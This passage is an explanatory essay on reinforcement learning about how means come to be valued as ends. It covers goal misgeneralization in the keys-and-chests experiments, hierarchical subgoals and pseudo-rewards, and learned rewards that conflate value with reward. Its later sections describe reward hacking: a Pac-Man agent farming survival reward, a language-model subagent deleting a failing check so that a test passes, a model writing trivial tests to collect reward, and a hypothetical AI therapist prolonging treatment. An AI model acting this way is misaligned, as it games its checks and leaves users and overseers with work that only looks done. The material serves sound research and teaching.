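In the simplest version, the agent describes a state by a list of features, such as one that is 1 if the agent is holding a key and 0 if it isn't. Each feature *φᵢ* has a weight *wᵢ*, and the value of the state is the weighted sum:

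$$V(s) = \sum_i w_i\, \phi_i(s)$$

The agent still learns from the TD error δ, but instead of changing one entry in a table, it changes every weight in proportion to its feature:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \alpha\,\delta\,\phi_i(s)$$

Suppose an agent trains in rooms where two features, "holding a key" and "a locked chest is near", always occur together. The key opens the chest, so the correct value is 9. Each feature's weight starts at 0, and the step size is 0.1. The first error is 9, which raises each weight by 0.9 and the value to 1.8. The next error is 7.2, which raises each weight by another 0.72. The two weights always change by the same amount, so they settle at 4.5 each.

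Now the agent picks up a key in a room with no chest. The key feature is 1 and the chest feature is 0, so the agent values the state at 4.5, although the key is worth nothing there.

Training did not require this particular split, since any two weights that add up to 9 fit the training rooms perfectly, including 9 and 0, or 0 and 9. The split depends partly on how large each feature's value is. If the key is easier to detect, and its feature is 2 instead of 1, the same procedure ends with the key contributing 7.2 and the chest 1.8. The split also depends on what the agent learned earlier. If the agent first trained in rooms where a key by itself led to a reward of 9, the key's weight is already 9 when chests appear. There is no error left to learn from, so the chest's weight stays at 0 and the agent values a key at 9 everywhere.

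Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, found similar effects in neural networks. They trained 108 agents to reach objects such as a red cross in small mazes, some in one stage and some in two stages with different goals. They then offered each agent every pair from a set of 24 objects, many of them new to it. The agents tended to pursue objects that shared a feature with their training goal, and shape usually influenced their choices more than color. Values learned in the first stage persisted after the second. Agents learned to value the second goal's new feature much less when the two goals shared a feature.

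Brown and Young also fitted a model in which an object's value is a weighted sum of its features. If color and shape are equally noticeable and don't affect each other, an object that shares only one of them with the goal gets half the goal's value, just as the key alone gets 4.5 out of 9. A version of the model without training order did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences.

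A means is therefore likely to keep its value where it no longer leads to the end if three conditions hold:

- the means and the end go together in training
- the means is easier to detect than the end
- nothing in training separates them.

The second condition makes the error larger, but the key kept half the value even when both features were equally easy to detect.

As with the two corridors, an error of this kind does harm only if it changes the agent's choice. The agent would choose a coin worth 6 over the useless key, but not a coin worth 3. Learning more accurate values does not always improve the agent's choices. *Reinforcement Learning From State and Temporal Differences* (Weaver and Baxter, 1999) gives examples with only two or three states in which TD learning with features starts from the best policy and ends with a worse one.

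### The keys-and-chests experiment

In the best-known experiment on this problem, described in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) adapted a video game to test an idea that Matthew Barnett had proposed in 2019. The agent moves through a maze that contains keys and chests. It picks up any key it touches, and the key appears in an inventory in the top right corner of the screen. If the agent touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and uses up the key. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and nothing for keys.

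The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent was a neural network that saw the maze as an image. By default, the researchers trained agents for 200 million steps on 100,000 different mazes.

In the test mazes, the agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory. Its average reward was much lower than in training. Langosco and colleagues describe the agent's objective as collecting as many keys as possible "while sometimes visiting chests", a strategy that works well when chests are plentiful. They suggest that the agent may have learned it because keys offered more frequent guidance than chests. Detours also reduced the reward only slightly,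 since with their discount factor of 0.999, a chest opened 50 steps later still counts for 95% as much.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, rebuilt the experiment with 3 keys and 10 chests in most training mazes, and 10 keys and 3 chests in the test mazes and the remaining training mazes. Agents given standard training still collected too many keys unless at least about 10% of the training mazes had surplus keys.

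The researchers explain mathematically why a few such mazes may not be enough. Suppose the return in each maze lies between 0 and 1, and 1% of training mazes have surplus keys. An agent that fails completely in those mazes but behaves perfectly in the rest loses only 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average return could therefore produce this agent. The share needed in practice varies with the task. In a game where Langosco's agents learned to run to the end of the level instead of to a coin, placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved their behavior.

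### Valued keys, habits and perception

The agent may have collected useless keys because the value of keys had spread to mazes where they were no longer needed. It might instead have learned a habit of moving toward any key it sees, without representing what keys are worth. Or it might have misperceived its situation, for instance by failing to detect how few chests were left.

*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) interprets the result as competent, goal-directed key collecting. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) allows such an interpretation only if the agent behaves badly in the new setting, visibly keeps its skills, and does nearly as well as possible at some other task that can be called its goal. These requirements rule out an agent that is just confused or clumsy. They don't distinguish an agent that values keys from one that approaches them out of habit, because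 a reliable habit would also produce a high score at collecting keys.

The agent probably hadn't just learned to repeat a fixed sequence of moves, since it found its way to keys in mazes it had never seen. It could still have learned a more general rule, such as "move toward the nearest key". Langosco and colleagues trained a network in which one part, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, estimates values. The critic's estimates guide the actor's training, but the actor doesn't use them to choose actions.

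In the coin game, the actor and the critic had learned different things. The critic gave high values to the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible, and the highest when the agent stood just in front of the final wall. When the researchers made this wall passable, the actor moved the agent through it all 114 times the agent got there, although the critic's estimate was higher in front of the wall than beyond it. An agent's behavior is therefore an unreliable guide to its stored values. A similar test for the keys would compare the critic's estimates for the same maze with and without unopened chests. If holding a key raised the estimate just as much without them, the key's value would have spread to that situation.

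The agent's attempts to reach its own inventory suggest that perception was part of the problem. But Abdel Sadek and colleagues gave their network separate inputs for the keys in the maze, the chests and the inventory, and it still collected too many keys, so confusion between maze keys and inventory keys in the image can't be the whole explanation. Their agent may also not have taken the number of chests into account.

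Perception may explain more of the result in another of Langosco's experiments. An agent trained to reach a yellow line was given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, and it went to the gem 89% of the time. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) traces this kind of preference to which color channel of the image an agent happens to use to detect its goal. For example, an agent that detects objects mainly through the green channel would hardly notice a red line, so its choice of the gem would be weak evidence of what it valued.

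The agents may also have more than one goal. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined an agent from the same research that had always found cheese in the top right corner during training. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent went to the corner in some mazes and to the cheese in others.

More recent work has not settled the question. Brown and Young summarized each agent's choices by giving every object a score. In 89.7% of the pairs left out of the fitting, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Agents that had stored a value for each feature would be expected to choose this consistently, but so could agents that detected some objects more readily than others, since the most noticeable object would tend to be chosen. Brown and Young also inferred values from choices, used one type of network and trained each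 agent only once.

### Interference between value estimates

Correcting a value that has spread can disturb other values. Suppose an agent gives the key and the chest a weight of 4.5 each, so it estimates the value of holding a key near a chest at 9. In a room with no chest, it discovers that the key is worth nothing, an error of −4.5. With a step size of 0.5, the key's weight falls to 2.25. That improves the estimate for this room, but it also lowers the estimate for holding a key near a chest to 6.75, although nothing has changed there.

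This effect is called interference. Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, measure it by comparing the directions in which two states would push the network's adjustable numbers. For a weighted sum of features, the effect of an update at state *x* on the value of state *y* is

$$\Delta V(y) = \alpha\,\delta_x \sum_i \phi_i(x)\,\phi_i(y)$$

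The two rooms share only the key feature, so the sum is 1 and the change is 0.5 × (−4.5) × 1 = −2.25. The same overlap can help or harm the estimates. If both rooms had needed a lower value, one visit would have improved both.

Bengio and colleagues found that TD learning tends to produce neural networks that spread values very little from one situation to another, and they compared such networks to lookup tables. They trained networks on three Atari games and measured how an update at one moment of play affected the errors at moments up to 30 steps before or after. When a network learned from fixed targets, such as the values of an agent that had already finished training, an update also improved the estimates for nearby moments. With Q-learning, a TD method, this benefit was less than a tenth as large.

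Bengio and colleagues suspect that bootstrapping makes updates from neighboring states less similar. Suppose there is no reward or discounting, and a network gives six successive states the values 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Each state but the last has a value 1 lower than the next, so raising all of these values together reduces their errors. If the values are instead 1, 2, 1, 2, 1 and 2, the errors are just as large but alternate in sign. Raising all the values together now helps half the states and harms the other half, so the network can't gain much by treating neighboring states alike. When the researchers made the targets depend less on existing estimates and more on later rewards, updates from neighboring states changed the network in more similar directions.

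*Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) supports this finding but reports that an update at one state has a larger effect on what the agent does at others under policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly. Langosco's actor learned by a policy-gradient method, so it is more plausible that key collecting spread through the policy and not only through stored values.

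Other researchers have studied how much damage interference does. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) argues that an update counts as interference only if it worsens some measure of performance, and that otherwise it may be useful generalization. In *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Liu, Wang and colleagues found that agents with more interference performed less stably, and that algorithms designed to reduce it improved performance on several classic control tasks. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) examines "churn", the unintended changes in a network's outputs for states that were not part of an update. These changes depend on both the network and the TD error, so a single large error could shift the values of many unrelated states.

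Network size may matter more than the learning method. In *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) studied whether agents can combine parts of different experiences into a route they have never taken as a whole. TD methods did this slightly better than Monte Carlo methods, but the difference between small and large networks was much greater. Bengio and colleagues, however, found less interference between states in larger networks trained by TD learning. The two results are compatible if large networks spread values more selectively, but neither study shows this directly.

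### Features that carry the right conditions

Spreading value to new states also makes an agent useful outside its training. Langosco's agent could reach keys and open chests in unfamiliar mazes only because it correctly generalized most of what it had learned.

With the right features, the value of the key can spread correctly too. Suppose the agent has a single feature that is 1 when the agent holds a key near a locked chest and 0 otherwise. Training gives this feature a weight of 9. The agent then values holding a key at 9 in any new room with a locked chest and at 0 in any room without one, even if it has never seen a room without one.

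If the agent also has the two original features, it needs more varied training. In rooms where all three features occur together, each gets a weight of 3, and a key alone is still worth 3 to the agent. Varied training without the combined feature isn't enough either. The table compares the values an agent learns when it trains on just one of the three situations with those it learns when it trains on all three equally often.

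| Situation | Correct value | Two features, key with chest only | Two features, all three situations | Three features, all three situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Key with chest | 9 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Key alone | 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Chest alone | 0 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |

When the key and the chest are the only features, no pair of weights fits all three situations, so the agent has to compromise. If a feature for the combination is added, the weights of the key and the chest fall to 0 and the combination gets the full 9.

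A neural network can learn combined features by itself, but it is unlikely to do so if the distinction never matters in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore tested methods that look for training mazes where the agent has high regret, which is the difference between the best possible return in a maze and the return the agent gets. An agent that wastes time on useless keys has high regret in mazes with surplus keys, so these methods select such mazes more often. Their most advanced method, which also created variations of the selected mazes, was robust even when only one maze in 100,000 originally had surplus keys.

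That result relied on a program that calculated the best possible return for each maze, and most real tasks have no such program. When the same method instead used the highest return the agent had achieved so far as its estimate of the best return, it did worse on keys and chests than standard training. With only three chests in a maze, the agent rarely got a high return by chance, so its estimated regret was low in the mazes it most needed to practice.

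## Subgoals with rewards of their own

The agent in the keys-and-chests experiment collected too many keys even though nobody had rewarded it for picking them up. Designers sometimes reward such a step on purpose. If a long task gives a reward only at the end, an agent that starts out acting at random may never reach that reward. Hierarchical reinforcement learning therefore splits the task into subtasks, such as getting the key, and the agent learns each one separately.

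### Two levels, two values

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, introduced "options", courses of action that can last many steps. An option has a set of states in which it can start, a policy (the subpolicy) that selects moves while it runs, and a condition for ending. "Fetch the key" might be available wherever the agent can see a key, and end once the agent is holding it. A chooser selects an option, the subpolicy runs until the option ends, and then the chooser selects again.

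The chooser values an option *o* by the reward that arrives while it runs plus the value of the state where it ends:

$$Q(s,o) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_1 + \gamma r_2 + \dots + \gamma^{k-1} r_k + \gamma^k V(s')\right]$$

*k* is the number of steps the option takes, and *s′* is the state where it ends. If the key is four steps away, γ is 0.9, and holding the key has a value of 9, then the chooser's value for "fetch the key" is 0.9⁴ × 9, or about 5.9.

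A designer can write the subpolicy by hand or let it learn from a subgoal value, a number attached to each state where the option can end. If this number is 1 for holding the key and 0 for ending anywhere else, the subpolicy's own value four steps from the key is 0.9⁴ × 1, or about 0.66. The agent now stores two values for the same trip, learned from different rewards.

If someone removes the prize, the chooser's 5.9 falls toward 0 as the agent keeps finding an empty room, and eventually the chooser selects something else. The subpolicy's 0.66 doesn't change, because the subpolicy still gets its 1 every time it reaches the key and so has no error to learn from. Similarly, more experience lowered the key's value in the building where the key led to the prize, but not in the one where the key itself gave a reward. By that test, the key is a means for the chooser and an end for the subpolicy.

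An agent can learn to reach subgoals that serve no larger goal. In a grid of four rooms, Sutton and colleagues trained eight subpolicies, or options, to reach the hallways between the rooms while the agent moved at random. The task itself had no goal and gave no rewards, yet the options' values reliably approached the correct ones. Such options are useful once there is a goal. When the goal was in a hallway, a planner using hallway options found the best route from every state within two rounds of updates, while a planner using single steps still had values of 0 for most states. But when the goal was in the middle of a room, an agent with only hallway options could reach it only by chance while moving between hallways.

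Kulkarni, Narasimhan and colleagues (2016), in *Hierarchical Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained both levels at the same time. Their chooser learns from the task's reward, and their subpolicy learns from a separate reward for reaching the goal the chooser has set. In one test, the agent starts in state 2 of a row of six states. The episode ends in state 1, with a reward of 1 if the agent has been to state 6 and 0.01 if it hasn't. A move to the right works only half the time and otherwise takes the agent left. An ordinary Q-learning agent learned to go straight to state 1 for a reward of 0.01. The two-level agent learned to set itself distant states as goals and averaged about 0.13. The best possible average is about 0.21, because even an agent that always tries to go right reaches state 6 in only one episode in five.

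### A room with two doors

Suppose an agent in a room has to reach a goal elsewhere in the building, and each step gives a reward of -1. The left door is 3 steps away, and the goal is 10 steps beyond it. The right door is 5 steps away, and the goal is 2 steps beyond it. The chooser selects "leave the room", and the subpolicy picks the door.

In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, Dietterich (2000) gives each way of ending a subtask a pseudo-reward, which is not part of the task's own reward. Suppose the subtask is to leave a room, each step has a reward of −1, and the left door is 3 steps away and the right door 5. If both doors have a pseudo-reward of 0, the subpolicy goes left, and the whole trip takes 13 steps instead of 7. Pseudo-rewards of −10 for the left door and −2 for the right, which match the rewards for the rest of the trip, make the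 subpolicy go right. But if the route beyond the right door later grows from 2 steps to 20, the agent still goes right under the old pseudo-rewards, although going left is now shorter.

| Pseudo-rewards (left, right) | Steps beyond the right door | Subpolicy's score, left | Subpolicy's score, right | Length of trip | Shortest trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 2 | −3 | −5 | 13 | 7 |
| −10, −2 | 2 | −13 | −7 | 7 | 7 |
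| −10, −2 | 20 | −13 | −7 | 25 | 13 |

A smaller change would have done no harm, because from this starting point the right door remains the better choice until the route beyond it is longer than 8 steps.

Dietterich calls a policy hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the same division into subtasks collects more reward. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask's own rewards and pseudo-rewards, given the policies of the subtasks below it. When the pseudo-rewards are 0, going left is recursively optimal but not hierarchically optimal.

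His method, MAXQ, aims for the weaker standard so that the agent can learn a subtask without reference to its purpose. In his main example, a taxi has to fetch a passenger and deliver them. The taxi learns once how to drive to a given place and uses that skill for both jobs, which is possible because the subtask leaves out the reason for the drive.

MAXQ keeps the reason for pursuing a subgoal one level up, in the higher-level task. In one situation, the taxi needs one move to reach the passenger and one action to pick them up, so MAXQ stores a value of −2 for getting the passenger. The trip to the destination and the drop-off then subtract 8 from the total reward, and the delivery adds 20, so MAXQ separately stores a value of 12 for finishing the job. This 12 is the instrumental value of having the passenger on board, and only the higher-level task stores it.

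Pseudo-rewards could distort these records. In the two-door room, the real reward is −5 for leaving by the right door and −2 for the rest of the trip. If the chooser's record of "leave the room" included the pseudo-reward of −2, its total would include the last two steps twice and come to −9 instead of −7. Dietterich writes that pseudo-rewards would "contaminate" the values in this way, so each subtask keeps one record with pseudo-rewards to select its moves and another without them to pass up to the chooser.

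When the right-hand route grows to 20 steps, the chooser therefore correctly records the trip's value as −25. But if "leave the room" is the only option, the chooser has no alternative to select. With a separate option for each door, it would learn values of −13 for the left and −25 for the right, and select the left. Dietterich suggests something similar for designers who are unsure of the right pseudo-rewards. They can give the agent several copies of the subtask with different pseudo-rewards and let it learn which works best.

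An agent can also adjust the pseudo-rewards itself. Thomas Dean and Shieu-Hong Lin proposed starting with guesses, solving the whole problem, replacing each guess with the value just calculated for that door, and repeating. They proved that this leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, but the agent has to solve the problem many times, which can take longer than solving it once without subtasks.

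Carelessly defined subtasks can also work against each other. Dietterich describes a robot that has to get from a left room to a goal in a right room. If the subtask for the right room counts both reaching the goal and leaving the room as success, the robot heads for whichever is closer. From most positions that is the door, so the robot returns to the left room, where the other subtask sends it back to the right. It then loops forever, even though each subpolicy is optimal for its own subtask.

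### Keeping the task's rewards in the subtask

In 2023, Sutton, Marlos Machado and others proposed a different safeguard in *Reward-Respecting Subtasks for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*. Many earlier methods trained a subpolicy only to reach a chosen state and ignored the main task's rewards and penalties along the way. A reward-respecting subtask includes them. When it ends, it also adds the main task's current estimate of the final state's value and a bonus for reaching a particular feature, such as a doorway.

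In the two-door room, suppose the bonus is 5 at either door. Going left scores −3 − 10 + 5 = −8, and going right scores −5 − 2 + 5 = −2, so the subpolicy goes right. After the right-hand route gets longer, the agent encounters the extra steps on its next trips, and its estimate for the right door falls from −2 toward −20. Once that estimate drops below −10 + 2 = −8, the left door scores higher and the subpolicy can learn to use it. The ending value now depends on the main task, but it is only as current as the stored estimate it comes from.

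Sutton and his coauthors found that such subtasks were much more likely to produce options useful for planning than subtasks whose only goal was the shortest path to a bottleneck such as a doorway. The bonus still steers the subpolicy toward the doorway. A large enough bonus could make it take a detour that loses a lot of reward, so designers have to choose the bonus's size carefully.

### Which level is the agent?

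If "the agent" means the subpolicy, it pursues the key for its own sake, because reaching the key is its whole task. For the whole system, the key is a means as long as the chooser keeps learning and gets regular chances to choose, because the chooser can then stop selecting that option.

In the design of Kulkarni and colleagues, a goal stays in force until the subpolicy reaches it or the episode ends. If someone put the key behind glass, the system could spend the rest of the episode at the glass, even if the chooser would by then rate another goal higher. The system would then behave as though the key were an end in itself. Sutton and colleagues show that a chooser can instead compare the value of continuing with the value of choosing again at every step, and interrupt the option when choosing again is better.

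The lower level also doesn't record whether a subgoal matters in itself. *Learning Representations in Model-Free Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Rafati and Noelle, 2018) describes a way for an agent to find its own subgoals by looking for structure and unusual events in a small memory of recent experience. In the paper's four-room test, the agent gets a reward of 10 for reaching a key and 100 for then reaching a car, while reaching a doorway earns no reward. In this task the key is therefore partly an end and the doorways are only means, but the lower level treats them all as places to reach.

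If a designer copied the key-fetching subpolicy into a new machine without its chooser, the machine would still fetch keys. The subpolicy would then be the whole agent, and it would have no mechanism for detecting that keys had become useless.

### Rewarding steps without a chooser

Designers often skip the second level and add rewards for useful steps to the task's own reward. Zhai, Baek and colleagues (2021) calculated how much computation this can save in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*. They counted rounds of value iteration, a planning method that updates the value of every state once per round. In a small maze where the goal was 8 steps from the start, the agent needed 8 rounds before it could find its way. With rewards at two points along the route, it needed only 3, the longest distance between neighboring points. The agent could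 head for the nearest reward instead of waiting for the goal's value to reach the start.

These results hold for deterministic environments in which the agent can reach each subgoal at most once per episode, as when it picks up a key and keeps it. If every route passes through the same subgoals in the same order, the agent still finds the shortest path. If different routes pass through different subgoals, the agent may take a longer route because the nearest subgoal could be on it. If the agent can return to a subgoal and collect the reward again, it may stay there and never go on to the goal.

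Zhai and colleagues illustrated the difference using a small Pac-Man game with a reward of 10 for winning and −10 for losing. The table shows the share of games the agent won after different amounts of training.

| Added reward | 500 episodes | 1,000 episodes | 2,500 episodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1% | 0.6% | 96.0% |
| 1 for each food pellet | 33.0% | 78.0% | 98.4% |
| 10 for each food pellet | 57.8% | 93.6% | 97.9% |
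| 1 for each pellet and 1 for each step survived | 1.9% | 2.5% | 12.9% |

Rewarding the agent for eating pellets made learning much faster, but by the end the agent without added rewards had nearly caught up. Rewarding survival left the agent playing worse even at the end of the researchers' training runs. Pac-Man has to survive to win, but the agent could collect this reward at every step. It concentrated on dodging the ghost, left pellets uneaten and was eventually caught.

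This agent has only one set of values, and the added rewards count toward the same total as winning. No chooser judges survival by what it leads to, so for this agent survival is an end in the full sense that the reward function allows. (One special form of added reward provably leaves the best policy unchanged.)

A planner can get the benefit of subgoal rewards without storing them. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) describes a game-playing agent that learns a game's rules, including how to win, and works out subgoals from them. To help it search for a plan, the agent assigns rewards for these subgoals to the states it reaches or imagines. If it learns that it was wrong about how to win, it derives new subgoals. Without the subgoal rewards, the agent could not solve any level of some of the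 90 test games, mostly those that required several steps in order before giving any reward.

### Commitment to a goal in people

If people also learn from reaching subgoals, their brains should register a prediction error when a subgoal becomes harder to reach, even if the final goal doesn't. José Ribas-Fernandes and colleagues tested this in 2011, in *A Neural Signature of Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*. Participants steered a truck to a package and then delivered it to a house. Sometimes the package jumped farther from the truck without changing the total distance, as if 4 steps to the package and 6 to the house had become 6 and 4. An agent that tracked only the delivery would have no prediction error, because it would still be 10 steps from finishing.

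The researchers found a response to these jumps in electrical recordings from the scalp, and brain scans showed a response in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in monitoring how actions are going. When participants chose between two packages, they went by total distance and showed no preference for the nearer one. The two results fit a system in which pseudo-reward affects learning within a subtask but not the choice between subtasks. The brain response is weaker evidence by itself, since a package that moves farther away may also require more attention or new planning.

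O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues (2014), in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain*, propose that people weigh costs and benefits carefully while selecting a goal, but once committed, they judge things mainly by progress toward it, and each bit of progress releases dopamine. Someone might hesitate for a long time over which task to start, then spend hours on a game of solitaire that they would not have called worthwhile beforehand.

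In this account, the engaged goal takes over only temporarily. People keep learning what the activity is worth, but this knowledge has little effect until they next select a goal, so someone can finish a bad film and then avoid similar ones. A long lack of progress also makes them reconsider, although they usually change their plan before they give up the goal. O'Reilly and colleagues support the proposal with a computer model and known facts about the brain, but they arrived at it partly from everyday observations, so it is better treated as a hypothesis than as a finding.

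In *Subjective functions*, Gershman (2025) gives a computational reason for such commitment. An agent that fixes a goal has a much smaller problem to solve until it chooses again. But it may persist with a poor goal, as people do in several studies Gershman cites. He adds that persistence may be useful when many goals compete for attention or computation is scarce.

The chooser Gershman proposes favors goals that are likely to turn out better than the agent currently estimates, so it stops favoring a goal once the agent can predict that goal's value accurately. Under this rule alone, an agent would stop fetching a key as soon as it had learned to do so reliably, even if it still needed the key to get the prize. Gershman therefore also considers a mixture that gives some weight to a goal's ordinary value.

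### Subgoals in language-model agents

An agent built on a language model can store a subgoal as a sentence. *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan et al., 2025) splits web tasks between a planner, which writes a list of high-level steps, and an executor, which carries them out by clicking and typing. The planner revises the list after each of the executor's actions because a page's contents can't be predicted. It can therefore drop a step as soon as the step stops being useful. The executor gets no separate reward for completing a step.

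Delegating a subtask in words can still cause the two-door problem. Suppose a planner wants customers to be able to log in again, but tells a second model only to make a failing test pass. The second model could delete the failing check, which would complete the subtask but leave customers locked out. Like a reward for leaving the room that omits the distance beyond the door, the instruction covers the subtask but not the goal it serves. Explaining the reason for the request takes one more sentence, and a capable model could use it to reject the shortcut.

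The condition that Zhai and colleagues identified applies when developers reward a model for intermediate steps. A model can earn the reward for fixing a particular bug only once. But if it is rewarded for every passing test and can write its own tests, it could collect the reward repeatedly by writing trivial ones.

Training can also tie the lower level's reward to the whole task. In 2024, Yifei Zhou and colleagues introduced ArCHer, a method for training language models on tasks that take several messages, such as guessing a hidden word by asking questions. The higher level learns to estimate how much each message contributes to eventual success. The lower level, which selects the words within a message, learns from that estimate instead of a fixed bonus. If the estimate is accurate, a question that only looks useful should receive little reward.

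## When learned value is used as a reward

Designers who reward intermediate steps usually choose the steps themselves. They can also train a model to infer a reward from people's choices, then train an agent to maximize that reward. But people often choose something because of what it leads to, so the agent may receive the learned reward for a means as though it were an end.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant sees her choose vegetables over ice cream. She could make this choice for either of two reasons. If she prefers the taste of vegetables, the assistant should cook them more often. If she dislikes them and only wants to be healthy, it should look for healthier ice cream.

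This mistake is harder to correct than a badly chosen pseudo-reward. A pseudo-reward guides one part of an agent, while the chooser still learns from the task's own reward. Here the agent's only reward is the learned one, so recomputing its values from that faulty reward wouldn't help.

### Mixing reward with value

Marklund and colleagues call a learned reward *r̂* a conflation of reward and value if, apart from its scale, it is a weighted average of the two:

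$$c\,\hat{r}(s) + k = (1-\beta)\,r(s) + \beta\,V_*(s)$$

Here *r* is the true reward, *V*∗ is the value of a state under the best policy, and β is the degree of conflation (0 < β ≤ 1). The constants *c* > 0 and *k* allow for a change of units or a fixed bonus in every state, neither of which changes the best policy.

The example has three states. The agent gets a reward of 0 in the "common state", −1 at the "instrumental goal" and a large reward *M* at the "terminal goal". On each step that it tries to leave the common state, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental goal. From there it can move to the terminal goal, which always sends it back to the common state. It can also stay in the common state or at the instrumental goal indefinitely. The task never ends, and the aim is to maximize the average reward per step.

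Suppose *M* is 20 and ε is 0.01. An agent that keeps moving stays in the common state for about 100 steps, then spends one step at each goal. It receives a total reward of 20 − 1 = 19 every 102 steps, an average of about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives 1 at the instrumental goal instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True average reward | Learned average reward |
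|---|---|---|
| Stays in the common state | 0 | 0 |
| Keeps moving through both goals | 0.19 | 0.21 |
| Stays at the instrumental goal | −1 | 1 |

An agent trained on the learned reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal, which is the worst possible behavior by the true reward.

The error in the learned reward corresponds to a small β. Under the best policy, the value of the instrumental goal is 18.6 higher than that of the common state, and the value of the terminal goal is 19.8 higher. Mixing about 10% of these values into the true reward produces the learned reward in the example. About 6% is enough to make the agent stay, because the instrumental goal then gives a reward of about 0.2 per step, as much as the agent would average by moving on.

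### When a small error does great harm

Marklund and colleagues attribute this sensitivity to two properties of the environment:

- the agent can't often visit the states with high reward
- it can often visit some states that have high value but a reward well below average.

Changing the example shows why both matter. If the agent could always leave the common state at once (ε = 1), it would reach the terminal goal every three steps. The same learned reward would average 7 for moving and only 1 for staying, so the agent would keep moving. It would do so even if the learned reward consisted entirely of value. The error would also be harmless if the agent had to leave the instrumental goal after one step, because it couldn't collect the extra reward repeatedly.

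If *M* is 1,000 and ε is 0.001, a β of about 0.002 is enough to make the agent stay. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, the agent ends up with the worst possible average once *M* is large enough and ε small enough. This counts against the hope that rewarding useful steps would at worst make an agent follow the route a person would take.

The proof applies only to the three-state example, and there is no general theorem for environments with the two properties. The researchers also expect their definition to be too strict for real learned rewards, which are unlikely to be an exact weighted average of reward and value.

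The practical examples are hypothetical. In one, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder, who learn to resist a compulsion for a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose its reward function, learned from transcripts of professional therapists, rewards each short period of resistance. A cured patient leaves and brings no more reward, so the AI therapist could get the most reward by repeating the short exercises forever. Its provider would probably notice and fix this fault, but the learned reward function might also reward other intermediate steps.

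### How preference learning can recover value

In a common method of reward learning, people compare pairs of short clips of an agent's behavior. The method assumes that they tend to choose the clip with more reward in it:

$$P(h \text{ over } h') = \sigma\left(\sum_{s \in h} r(s) - \sum_{s \in h'} r(s)\right)$$

Here *h* and *h′* are the two clips, and σ turns a difference in scores into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 50%, and a difference of 0.9 gives about 71%. The method fits the rewards to best predict people's choices.

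But people may also consider what will happen after a clip ends. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models this by adding the value of the final state to the clip's score, and calls the total the bootstrapped return. For example, people may prefer a chess clip in which their side captures a queen, even though they only want that side to win the game.

Suppose someone compares two one-step clips from the corridor. Both start at the entrance, but the agent picks up the key in one and waits in the other. Neither clip contains any reward, so the standard method predicts that the person will choose at random. But a person who knows about the prize compares a state worth 9 with one worth 8.1 and chooses the key about 71% of the time. The method can fit these choices only by assigning the key 0.9 more reward than the entrance.

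Marklund and colleagues prove this result for any environment with finitely many states. They assume that people judge by bootstrapped return, that each pair of clips shows two single steps from the same state, and that the comparisons link all the states. With unlimited data, the learned reward then equals the value function plus a constant, so β is 1. In the three-state example, staying at the instrumental goal would give a reward of 18.6 per step, while moving on would give about 0.4.

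Longer clips would contain more of the true reward, so the method would learn some mixture of reward and value. The researchers expect severe misalignment with longer clips too, but their theorem covers only one-step comparisons and depends on people judging clips in the way the model assumes.

### Paying for changes in value

Designers can use estimates of value to speed up learning without changing what the agent should do. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, studied rewards of this form, added to the task's own:

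$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Φ, the potential, is any function that gives each state a number, such as a rough estimate of its value. The method, called potential-based shaping, pays the agent for moving to a state with a higher potential and charges it for moving to a lower one. Over a whole episode, the discounted payments cancel except for the potential of the starting state:

$$[\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0)] + \gamma[\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)] + \dots = -\Phi(s_0)$$

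If the episode ends, the final state must have a potential of 0. Every policy starting from the same state therefore gains or loses the same amount, so the best policy stays the best even if the potential is a poor estimate of value.

Suppose a designer rewards the corridor agent on every step with the stored value of its current state. Standing at the open door gives 10 per step, or 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 in total if the agent never leaves. Taking the prize would end these rewards, so the agent leaves it there. If the designer instead uses the stored values as a potential, each step spent standing at the door gives 0.9 × 10 − 10 = −1, for a total of −10. Taking the prize gives 10 + 0 − 10 = 0, which is better by 10, the same margin as under the task's own reward.

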